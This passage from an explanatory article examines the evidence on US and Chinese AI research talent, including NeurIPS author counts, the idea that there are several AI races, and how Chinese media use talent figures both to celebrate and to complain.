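The article lists talent among China's advantages, but it also quotes Sheehan's view that the United States might have a "slight edge" in research talent. It supports this view with the finding that 57% of the most elite researchers, those with oral papers at NeurIPS 2022, worked in the United States. If it had used the Carnegie Endowment's later figures for all authors, it would have put China ahead. Even a careful fact-check can therefore reach a different verdict on talent depending on the year and which researchers it counts.

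The experts' estimates of the American lead in models ranged from about three to 18 months. By then, in every NeurIPS count since 2019, more researchers had earned their first degree in China than in any other country, so that lead was not enough to put China's models ahead. It could still matter later, because a student who publishes a first paper in 2025 may not run a laboratory until the 2030s.

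There is also probably more than one race. Kyle Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to build artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human abilities. His earlier Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), describes separate contests over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP. A factory that installs AI-controlled robots needs engineers and technicians more than it needs NeurIPS authors, so a count of those authors is weak evidence about which country leads in adoption.

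Chinese media use the same figures both to celebrate and to complain. In TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) repeated a joke that the contest between American and Chinese AI should be called the "985 University Cup", after a government program for China's top universities. As support, zhangxinyue cited the fact that five of the 12 founders of Elon Musk's company xAI were of Chinese descent. But a count by ancestry doesn't show how many of the founders studied at Chinese universities, and one of the five, Greg Yang, went to Harvard.

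State media have also highlighted foreign praise. In July 2025, China Central Television broadcast an interview in which Huang said the world's AI industry would depend heavily on China's strengths in engineering, manufacturing and talent, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He added that China's AI would keep advancing without Nvidia. Chinese viewers could take this as a compliment, but in Washington Huang was using the same point to argue for selling more chips.

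The complaints concern how the United States treats Chinese students. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, wrote that the United States was undermining its ability to attract talent by questioning and deporting them at Washington's Dulles airport. Sheehan and Zhuang give a similar warning, though the magazine has less reason than they do to want the United States to succeed.

凤凰网 used Ma's essay to celebrate China's ability to train people, which it called the country's hidden trump card. It described Ma's advice to let more Chinese graduate students into the United States as thought-provoking, but did not mention that China might then keep fewer of the researchers it trains.
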